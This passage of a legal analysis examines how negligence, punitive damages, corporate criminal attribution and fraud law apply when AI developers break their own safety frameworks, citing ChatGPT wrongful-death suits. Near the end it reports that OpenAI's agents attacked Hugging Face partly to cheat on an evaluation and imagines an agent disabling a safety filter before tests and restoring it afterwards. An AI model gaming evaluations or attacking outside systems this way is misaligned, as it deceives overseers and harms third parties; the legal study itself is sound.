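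If investors bought 100 million shares at a price that the lie had inflated by $10, and the price fell by that amount when the truth came out, they could claim $1 billion in damages. If the price didn't move, they would probably recover nothing, although the SEC could still sue. Prosecutors could charge the executives with securities fraud if they could prove that the executives knew the report would mislead investors, but launching without the filter would not itself be the crime.

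In case 3, anyone who buys shares after the announcement can know about the missing filter. If the price falls because investors dislike the decision, existing shareholders lose money, but not because of a lie. They might bring a separate claim that the directors neglected their duties to the company.

The announcement would have to be complete, because telling investors that the filter is off while hiding the test results could still mislead them about the danger. It would also come too late for anyone who had already bought shares from the company after the executives secretly decided to break the promise. If a registration statement containing the old promise took effect during that time, the company could be liable to those buyers even if it had kept quiet only to finish planning its vaccine work.

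## Private claims: negligence, assumed duties and contract

The people hurt in case 4 would sue mainly for negligence, and a jury could award them far more than SB 53's $1 million. The broken framework would be some of their best evidence, but they wouldn't win merely by proving that the company broke it.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

A negligence claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Nobody is hurt in cases 1 to 3, so no one has a negligence claim over those launches, however careless the developer was. Purely financial losses usually don't support a claim either. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a nearby gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

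California law starts from a broad duty of care. *AB 316*, a California Legislature bill analysis, summarises the rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". The company would argue that it has no duty to protect strangers from a criminal. Courts often accept that argument from a bystander, but the company supplied the model the customer used, so it probably owed the victims a duty.

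Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. A jury would weigh the burden of the filter, mainly slower service and lost sales, against the likelihood and severity of a poisoning.

Causation may be the hardest part, because the claimants must show that the filter would probably have stopped this customer. The claimants would have a good argument if tests showed that the filter blocks nine in ten similar requests, but if it blocks four in ten, they would probably need evidence about this customer's own requests. Even if the filter had blocked those requests, the customer might have found the same instructions elsewhere.

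The company could argue that the customer's crime, rather than the missing filter, was the legal cause. That argument usually fails if the crime is the danger that made the conduct careless. The framework matters most here because it shows that the company promised the filter expecting people to seek help with biological weapons. The company's tests also showed that the model could help them, so it could hardly call the crime unforeseeable. A framework is weaker proof of how likely a danger was, since a careful company also plans for unlikely ones.

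### The company's own rules as evidence

Most American courts let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own safety policy. They treat the breach as evidence of negligence but not as conclusive proof, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which involved a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that the police department's rules on emergency driving were admissible on this basis.

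A minority of courts, including Virginia's, generally exclude such rules. The classic argument comes from *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), in which Minnesota's Supreme Court complained that admitting them would leave a company worse off the more careful it was in writing rules. Mowshowitz makes much the same complaint about SB 53.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. Their American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, which could have warned them of the weather. Few tugs carried receivers, but the court still held the owner responsible, because courts ask what is reasonable and not just what is customary. On this view, a jury could use a published standard, such as the US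 government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, to decide what a reasonable developer would do.

A voluntary standard can influence a verdict, but "legal force" overstates that influence. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* hadn't broken a voluntary standard. The court made its own judgement about radios, which were cheap and available, and another court could find a developer negligent even if it had fully complied with a weak safety framework. One company's promise is also weaker evidence of reasonable care than a standard that many developers accept. Nobody can use negligence law to enforce either the promise or the standard until someone has been hurt.

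The tugboat case partly answers the complaint from *Fonda*. A developer that promises nothing isn't safe, because its victims can show the jury a rival's framework as evidence that better protection was possible. The complaint is more persuasive when it concerns specific promises, since a jury will find a broken numerical limit more damning than a broken promise to act "appropriately". A judge can deal with this by telling the jury that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. That seems better than excluding the evidence, because in case 4 exclusion would keep the jury from learning that the company itself had considered the filter necessary.

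Amending the framework before the launch would help the company less here than under SB 53. It would not have broken a promise, but the deleted promise would still show that the company knew of a safer way to release the model.

Violating a statute supports a negligence claim more strongly than violating a company policy. California presumes negligence if a defendant's violation of a statute injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. The victims in case 4 could try to use SB 53 to raise this presumption. The company would answer that the legislature meant to prevent incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, not the poisoning of three. No court appears to have decided the question.

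### Undertaking to protect others

A company can also take on a duty that it would not otherwise have had. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, covers anyone who undertakes, even for free, to provide a service to another party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third persons. If the provider performs it carelessly, it is liable to an injured third person under any one of three conditions:

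- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the provider had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim; or
- the harm happened because the other party or the victim relied on the provider.

The victims in case 4 would first have to show that the filter was a service to someone else, such as screening the company performed for its customers, and not just a feature of its own product. The company also promised the filter but never switched it on, and courts disagree about whether a promise alone counts as an undertaking.

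Whether the first condition is met depends on what the risk is compared with. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at a dangerous junction where a property developer was supposed to install traffic lights but hadn't finished. The California Supreme Court held that the delay had not increased the risk, because the junction was already dangerous. The example company would argue that its missing filter likewise left people no worse off than if it had never promised one. The victims could respond that *Paz* is different because the company created the danger itself by releasing the model.

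Case 4 doesn't meet the second condition, because the poisoner hasn't handed over a duty to anyone. It might if the poisoner worked for a laboratory that had a duty to supervise its staff and had left the screening to the company.

Reliance is just as difficult to show for victims who had never heard of the framework, but the laboratory's reliance would be enough. If the laboratory had dropped its own monitoring because the company falsely reported that the filter was running, the false report would have helped to cause the harm.

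The ordinary negligence claim is therefore stronger in case 4. An assumed duty matters more when a company's only relevant act was a promise to help. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A plaintiff facing that defense would have a better answer if the developer had promised to report threats to the police and someone had relied on that promise.

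### Punitive damages

To win punitive damages in California, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable" conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, someone senior must have committed, authorised or approved the misconduct.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. There was evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and chose not to pay for inexpensive improvements. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

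Case 4 resembles *Grimshaw*. The executives knew the test results, left out the filter to protect sales and then lied about it. Their own framework shows they understood the danger and the remedy. If the victims' losses came to $30 million, punitive damages could reach roughly $270 million, nine times that amount, because the U.S. Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

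If a trial customer hurt someone, the staff's sincere misunderstanding of the promise would help the company in case 2 less than it might expect. The jury would ask whether the staff had consciously disregarded the danger, and they knew that the model was above the threshold and the filter was off. A better defence would be that they had honestly judged a few hundred business customers to be low-risk. A developer that follows its framework can also cite its compliance in its defence, since careful testing and review are evidence against conscious disregard.

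### Two California laws on AI and liability

California's *AB 316*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

This matters little in case 4, where a person caused the harm, but it matters a great deal if a developer's agents attack another business. The developer could not escape liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did, which is nearly the same argument. DLA Piper (2025) considers it unclear how courts will interpret the law. A developer whose framework describes agents escaping control would have trouble making either argument.

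*SB 813* began as an attempt to give developers more protection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and that certified developers in return be protected from injury lawsuits when customers misuse their products. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury described an early draft as a "certification shield", because certified developers would have had a defence against certain claims.

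The version that Newsom signed in September 2026 contains no shield. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for approving the organisations that assess AI risks. A developer can therefore use a good audit as evidence, but a jury can still find the developer negligent.

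### The wrongful-death suits

The lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT are the closest real test of these legal rules. They mostly concern rules for the chatbot's everyday behaviour, not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, but the plaintiffs use relaxed safeguards as evidence in the same way that a plaintiff could use a broken framework commitment.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm but dropped that rule in May 2024, five days before it launched the model GPT-4o. The new instructions told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm but also never to "change or quit the conversation". The parents say that OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025, and that Adam's use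 grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. They also accuse OpenAI of bypassing its own testing protocols to launch GPT-4o sooner.

If they can prove this, the abandoned rule shows that OpenAI knew of a stronger safeguard and could provide it. The increase in Adam's use is weaker evidence, because the timing alone doesn't prove that the change caused it.

Other families make similar arguments. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the parents of 19-year-old Sam Nelson say that OpenAI had removed programming that ended dangerous conversations. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan to stop her medication, rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*,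 they argue that OpenAI had a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text and could have made one against giving prescription advice.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and says he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. In the Nelson and Wan cases, OpenAI says it has since updated or withdrawn the version involved. California generally doesn't let claimants use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. No similar rule stops claimants from using evidence that a company weakened a safeguard before the injury.

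Many of the families also claim strict product liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies to the extent that they concerned defects in its app rather than ideas expressed in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The parties then settled. Negligence claims can succeed whether or not software counts as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design, although the judge had ruled that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. An EU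 directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after December 9, 2026.

The rulings against OpenAI so far are procedural. In February 2026 the California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the California cases, which numbered 12 according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge ruled that a related pending state case was not reason enough to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI was negligent or ChatGPT was defective.

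### Why contract rarely helps the public

A contract requires a bargain, and a developer that posts a safety framework on its website asks for nothing in return. People outside a contract can sometimes enforce it if it was made for their benefit, but a framework isn't a contract, and a pledge to a government rarely shows an intention to let members of the public sue. Courts can enforce a promise without a bargain if someone reasonably relied on it, but few people could show that they changed their plans because of a testing policy.

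Ordinary users have a contract with the developer, but the developer wrote it. Terms of service usually disclaim promises about quality and cap damages. The developer can also use them to defend against an injury claim, as OpenAI is trying to do in the Raine case.

Elon Musk had a much closer connection to the promises he sued over. He said he had given OpenAI $38 million after its co-founders assured him that it would remain a nonprofit devoted to developing AI safely. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, saying that "there were assurances made, and promises made" about OpenAI's structure (Thubron, in *Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heads to jury trial*). The jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment.

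On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal. The three-year limit is a particular problem for anyone who waits to see how far a company will go as it gradually abandons a promise.

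A business customer can avoid most of these difficulties by writing the framework into its contract. Suppose a drug company's $3 million-a-year contract requires the example company to follow the framework as published on the date of signing, so that the developer can't escape the promise by amending the framework later. If the drug company discovers that the filter is off and spends $400,000 on a replacement, it can claim that sum without proving negligence or waiting for an injury. It would have the same claim in cases 1, 2 and 3, because a company that breaks a contract normally owes compensation whether it lied, misread the document or acted to save lives.

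## How the law decides what a company knew and intended

A prosecutor, unlike a customer suing over a broken contract, usually has to prove what the developer knew. In case 1 the executives knew everything, so this would be easy to prove once the documents came out. In a large company, though, the important facts are often spread among people who never share them with each other, and the outcome then depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

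Suppose an evaluator at the example company finds that the new model is above the biological-weapons threshold and saves the result in a database. A product manager then releases the model without the filter, which isn't ready. She knows the filter is missing but assumes the model is below the threshold. The chief executive knows only the launch date. California could still collect its SB 53 penalty, which doesn't require proof of knowledge. But suppose it were also a crime to knowingly release a model above the threshold without a filter. None of the laws described so far contains such an offence, but imagining one makes the rules of attribution easy to compare.

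### The American rule

In American federal courts, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee, senior or not, commits it within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), about a railroad that secretly undercut its own published prices. The published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds, and the traffic managers agreed to refund five cents to keep the customer from shipping by water. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $18,000 on each. The railroad objected that this punished innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, ruling that Congress could hold a company responsible for its agents' crimes and treat it as knowing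 what they did within their authority.

A company can be guilty of a crime that it told its employee not to commit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld Hilton's conviction over a purchasing agent's part in a boycott. Hotels in Portland had agreed to favour suppliers who paid towards a campaign to attract conventions, and the agent threatened to drop a supplier that hadn't paid. His managers had twice told him to stay out of the boycott, and he said he had acted out of anger at the supplier's representative. The court held that a company can't escape liability by giving general instructions without making a serious effort to enforce them. The ruling concerned the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, but federal courts have taken the same approach to other crimes.

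*Hilton* matters to AI developers because a safety framework is partly a set of instructions to staff. If a manager knowingly skips a required safeguard to meet a launch date, the company can't defend itself in federal court just by showing that its framework prohibited this. If the company seriously enforced its framework, prosecutors might decide not to charge it, or a judge might reduce the fine.

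Some states have a narrower rule. In New York, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager took part in the crime, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it.

The example company would probably escape conviction under the basic federal rule, because the product manager who released the model didn't know it was above the threshold, and the evaluator who did know wasn't the one who released it. If the evaluator had emailed her the result and she had gone ahead anyway, the company would be guilty, even though its chief executive knew nothing.

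### Adding up what employees know

Some American courts let jurors combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law requires for large withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if each of three employees knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the judge fined it $1.24 million. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the verdict, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge just as they divide up work.

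On that reasoning, the example company knew both that the model was above the threshold and that the filter was missing. But the bank's offence also required willfulness. The court based that finding on evidence about individual employees and on the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, not simply on the combined knowledge of innocent employees.

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the method of pooling employees' knowledge to prove that a company acted knowingly. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material without disclosing business ties that could have biased its advice. A jury found that it had knowingly submitted false claims for payment, a civil violation that triples the damages. The appeals court set aside that finding because the judge's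 instructions had let jurors reach it by combining innocent facts known to different employees, who might never have spoken to one another.

Courts are also reluctant to combine what different employees knew in securities cases, though they may infer that someone senior must have known a statement was false. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), the federal appeals court in Chicago gave the example of a carmaker that announces sales of a million vehicles when it has sold none. Investors wouldn't have to identify the official who knew, because anyone who approved such an announcement would have known it was false. An AI developer's false claim that a required filter is running might support the same inference if executives normally approve safety claims.

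*Science Applications* is the fairer decision, because adding up what different employees know can turn poor communication into something close to lying, even when nobody lied. The court still let the government win by showing that the company's structure had prevented it from learning the truth. That could amount to deliberate ignorance or recklessness, which both count as knowledge under the false-claims law. Not every court has followed *Science Applications*, and a federal judge accepted a form of collective knowledge in the pipeline prosecution of the Californian utility PG&E.

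### The English rule

English courts traditionally required proof that the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the crime. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on its shelves. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the shop manager's failure to notice did not count as Tesco's own, because he was too junior to represent the company's mind.

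Even a director may not be senior enough under the old rule. *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance shared by the Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office, explains that the person must have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter. Prosecutors therefore look at who had authority over the decision. An AI developer's framework could help them by naming the person who approves a release. The rule makes large companies especially hard to convict because their boards delegate so much.

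Parliament has widened the rule twice. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of fraud, bribery and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that section 250 of the new Act extends this test to every UK criminal offence committed after June 29, 2026.

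A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says this depends on a person's real influence rather than their title. The company can be liable even if it didn't authorise the crime. Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers* quotes the government's explanation that it is enough if the act was "of a type" the manager had authority to undertake.

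Unlike the American rule, the English rule now applies even if the manager didn't intend to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a company could even be guilty of a fraud in which its own manager stole from it. Good compliance procedures are not a defence, although they may persuade prosecutors that a case isn't in the public interest. 25 Bedford Row's *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, written by barristers before the bill passed, objects that a senior manager's fatal mistake could make a company guilty of manslaughter when the same mistake by a junior manager would not. Nobody knows how courts will draw the line between senior and junior managers. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the test by May 2026.

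Section 250 may also matter to American developers, since it covers certain non-UK companies, according to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The example company still wouldn't be guilty under the new rule. The product manager might count as senior if she runs one of its main products, but she would have to commit the whole offence herself, and she didn't know that the model was above the threshold. English courts have refused to combine several people's faults to make a company guilty, including when judges rejected attempts to build a manslaughter case against the operator of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people.

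### Corporate culture in Australia and senior officers in Canada

Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a prosecutor to prove a company's knowledge or intent through its culture. The prosecutor must show that the company authorised or permitted the offence, and can do so by proving that the company had a culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain one that required compliance. Culture includes the attitudes, policies and practices in the part of the company where the offence took place.

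This approach could make the example company guilty if its product teams regularly released models without checking the test results and managers accepted the practice. A single lapse in a company that normally checked would be much harder to prosecute. The approach is attractive because it blames the company rather than one employee, but prosecutors have rarely used it, so its limits remain unclear.

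Canada rewrote its rules after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 people in 1992. A company is now guilty of an offence that requires knowledge or intent if a senior officer, acting at least partly for the company's benefit, takes part in the offence, directs other staff to carry it out, or knows about their offence and fails to take all reasonable steps to stop it. Senior officers include directors and people who manage an important aspect of the business. The product manager might qualify, but she would still need to know that the model was above the threshold.

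Courts in both countries are more willing to combine several people's conduct when the offence requires only negligence. A Canadian court can combine several workers' acts, but a senior officer responsible for the relevant area must also have fallen far below the proper standard. Treating negligence differently seems sensible, because several people can be careless together without any of them knowing the whole truth.

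### Failing to prevent fraud

The United Kingdom has another way to hold companies responsible for staff who aren't senior managers. Under an offence that took effect on September 1, 2025, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee, agent or other associated person commits certain frauds to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees.

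Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in management knew about the fraud. The company can defend itself by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable not to have any.

The evaluator and the product manager's failure to talk is not fraud by itself. But if the product manager tells British customers that the filter is running in order to win their business, she has probably committed fraud, whether or not she knows about the threshold. The company would then have to prove, for example, that someone independent normally checks safety claims before customers see them. Publishing a framework wouldn't be enough if nobody followed it. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that missing records of prevention procedures may themselves be evidence against the company.

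### When the actor is an AI system

All these rules depend at some point on what a person did or knew. If the evaluator were an AI agent instead, it might run the tests overnight and record that the model is above the threshold, and no one might read the record. The company would possess the information, but no employee would know it. Even the court in *Bank of New England* could attribute only the product manager's knowledge to the company. If another agent had switched off the filter, there might also be no employee who committed the act.

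Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has argued that this is a dangerous gap. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he warns that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they transfer decisions from employees to algorithms. He proposes treating some algorithms as employees. Under the test in *Employed Algorithms* (2022), an algorithm qualifies if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If it then causes civil or criminal harm, the company would be liable just as it would be for a human employee.

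OpenAI would probably count as the employer of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, since it was running them in its own tests. The case is harder when a customer rents an agent. The developer trained the agent and earns money from it, but the customer chooses its tasks, so both companies might count as its employer.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls the proposal "an elegant repair" but raises three objections. First, a company would be guilty whenever its agent was, regardless of how good the company's safeguards were. Second, an AI has no state of mind, so courts would have to infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, which could be hard to prove. Third, prosecutors would have to fit the behaviour of software into crimes that legislators defined for people. Slabe would prefer a new offence based on failing to prevent harm.

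The complaint about safeguards applies equally to human employees under *Hilton*, so it is an objection to the American rule in general. The problem of mental state is more serious. If an agent disabled the filter before every performance test and restored it afterwards, a court might reasonably infer a purpose from that pattern. A single test result that nobody read shows no such pattern, and calling the agent an employee doesn't settle whether it "knew" what it had recorded.

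The requirement that an employee act to benefit the company is another difficulty. Slabe recounts that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to cheat on an evaluation. An employee who cheats on the employer's own test isn't obviously acting for the employer's benefit, so OpenAI might escape federal liability even if a court accepted that its agents were employees.

Diamantis's later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023), proposes criteria for any rule that makes companies answer for algorithmic harm, and concludes that most of the available liability models fail them. No American court appears to have adopted his employee test. California's AB 316 stops a civil defendant from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it doesn't establish what the AI or the company knew. For now, a prosecutor would have to concentrate on the people who ran the agent and what they knew about the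 risk.

### How safety records prove knowledge

Safety frameworks can bring together what the evaluator and the product manager each know. If the example company sent its test results and its safeguards report to a single committee, as OpenAI does, every member would know that the model was above the threshold and that the filter was missing. A signed approval would then show who knew these facts and when. If someone who knew both facts authorised the launch anyway, prosecutors would no longer need to combine the knowledge of different employees.

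A report in an executive's inbox doesn't prove that the executive read it, but prosecutors can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a reply, a meeting the next morning or a sudden change to the launch plan. The framework also helps them, because it shows that reading such reports was part of the executive's job. A company might try to keep its safety reviews secret by having lawyers run them. In the United States, however, attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, not the underlying facts, so the evaluator would still have to testify about the test result.

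Proof that a company knew of a danger isn't proof that it intended the harm. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two prosecutions of companies whose customers broke the law. The government alleged that officials had repeatedly warned FedEx that it was shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as everyone else. The website Backpage, by contrast, had edited prostitution advertisements and coached customers on how to get around its own rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. On this comparison, a risk report would show that a developer knew criminals might misuse its model, but prosecutors would need more to prove that it meant to help them, such as evidence that staff had taught criminals how to evade the model's filter.

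### Choosing not to know

A developer may be tempted not to test its models thoroughly or record the results, because those records give prosecutors proof of what it knew, and a company that never tests can truthfully say it didn't know.

The law can treat deliberate ignorance, or willful blindness, as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. It was a civil case, but the Court took the test from criminal law.

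On the original facts, the chief executive of the example company isn't deliberately ignorant, because he had no reason to suspect that the model was above the threshold. Suppose instead that early results had alarmed the evaluator's team and the chief executive told them to hold back the final report until after the launch. A jury could then treat him as knowing what he would have learned from the report. An executive who never asked has been careless, or perhaps reckless, but hasn't met the test for deliberate ignorance.

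A developer that avoids testing altogether can still be deliberately ignorant if it already believes the model is probably dangerous. That belief would be easier to prove if its previous model had come close to the threshold. A small company with no earlier results and little expertise could more plausibly claim that it had no idea the model was dangerous.

Not knowing about a model's risks protects a developer less from civil penalties than from charges for crimes that require knowledge. The EU requires providers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and a large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework violates SB 53 whatever the result would have been. Requiring developers to test would be a better solution than broadening the legal meaning of knowledge, because testing would also give them information they could use to prevent harm.

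### When executives are personally liable

An executive isn't guilty of a crime just because the company is. Prosecutors must normally prove that the executive committed the offence, ordered it or intentionally helped with it, and had the mental state the offence requires. In case 1, an executive who approved the false report could be personally liable for fraud. In the three-employee example, no employee could be convicted of the imaginary offence, because none of them knew both facts.

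The main exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, even though prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in a warehouse where the company stored food. Park said he had relied on his staff to fix the problem, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

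These convictions sometimes lead to heavier penalties. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. The government had not accused them of knowingly selling contaminated eggs.

The doctrine depends on the statute, so it applies only in certain fields. Congress made selling adulterated food or drugs a crime that requires no proof of a guilty mind, since customers can't inspect these products for themselves. Courts have also used the doctrine under some environmental laws, though prosecutors usually still have to prove knowledge if the offence requires it. As Slabe notes, the Supreme Court has mostly confined crimes that require no fault to public welfare offences and minor regulatory ones. SB 53 doesn't make it a crime for a developer to break its framework, so *Park*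 can't make an AI executive criminally liable for failing to stop the breach. If California made the breach a crime that required no fault, the example company's chief executive could be guilty even though he knew only the launch date, because he had the power to delay the launch.

Officers who agree to their company's crime can also be guilty under English law. Under some statutes, a director is guilty if the company committed the offence with the director's "consent, connivance or neglect". Consent requires knowledge of the material facts, but the Crown Prosecution Service notes that a court can infer consent without an express agreement. For fraud, careless supervision isn't enough. The officer must knowingly consent or connive (Kingsley Napley, 2025), and the chief executive in the example did neither.

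Directors and officers may also have to pay damages for poor supervision. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf if the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks, or knowingly ignored serious warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a case proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. In 2023, a Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about McDonald's.

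Directors of an AI developer would have a good defence against a shareholder suit if test results normally reached them and one did not. Shareholders would have a much stronger case if nobody had ever arranged for dangerous results to reach the board, though they would still have to prove bad faith, not just bad management.

### The three employees compared

Every row of the table except the one on fraud applies a rule to the imaginary offence of knowingly releasing a model above the threshold without a filter. The last column shows what would change if the evaluator had told the product manager the test result before she released the model.

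| Rule | Result if nobody knew both facts | Result if the product manager knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rule, without adding up knowledge | Company not guilty | Company guilty, even if she broke its policy |
| Collective knowledge, *Bank of New England* | Company probably knew both facts; willfulness would need further proof | Company guilty |
| *Science Applications* | Company not guilty, unless its structure shows deliberate ignorance | Company guilty |
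| English directing-mind rule | Company not guilty | Company probably not guilty, unless the board had given her full control of releases |
| UK senior-manager rule, from June 29, 2026 | Company not guilty | Company guilty if she counts as a senior manager |
| Australian corporate-culture rule | Company guilty if its culture tolerated such releases | Same, but easier to prove |
| Canadian senior-officer rule | Company not guilty | Company guilty if she counts as a senior officer |
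| UK failure to prevent fraud | Company guilty only if someone committed fraud to benefit it or its clients and it lacked reasonable procedures | Same |
| Diamantis's proposal, with an AI as the evaluator | Unclear, because a court would have to decide what the AI knew and whether to add it to her knowledge | Company guilty under the ordinary federal rule |
| Personal guilt of the chief executive | Not guilty, unless he deliberately avoided learning the facts | Same |

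## When breaking a safety promise is itself a crime

The offence of knowingly releasing a dangerous model without a filter is hypothetical, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge the example company before anyone was hurt would have to use an existing offence. Most of the available offences punish lying rather than the failure to include a filter. Laws for pipeline operators and banks are stricter, and a company can commit a crime under them by willfully neglecting its safety programme, even if it lies to nobody.

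### Wire fraud and the timing of the lie

The most serious crime that breaking a safety promise could amount to is wire fraud. The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023) covers anyone who devises a scheme to obtain money or property through false "pretenses, representations, or promises" and uses an interstate electronic communication to carry it out. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years. Prosecutors must show that the falsehood was material and that the defendant meant to defraud, but they don't have to show that anyone believed it or lost money.

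A company that knowingly breaks a promise usually isn't committing wire fraud, even though the statute mentions promises. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, explained why in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016).

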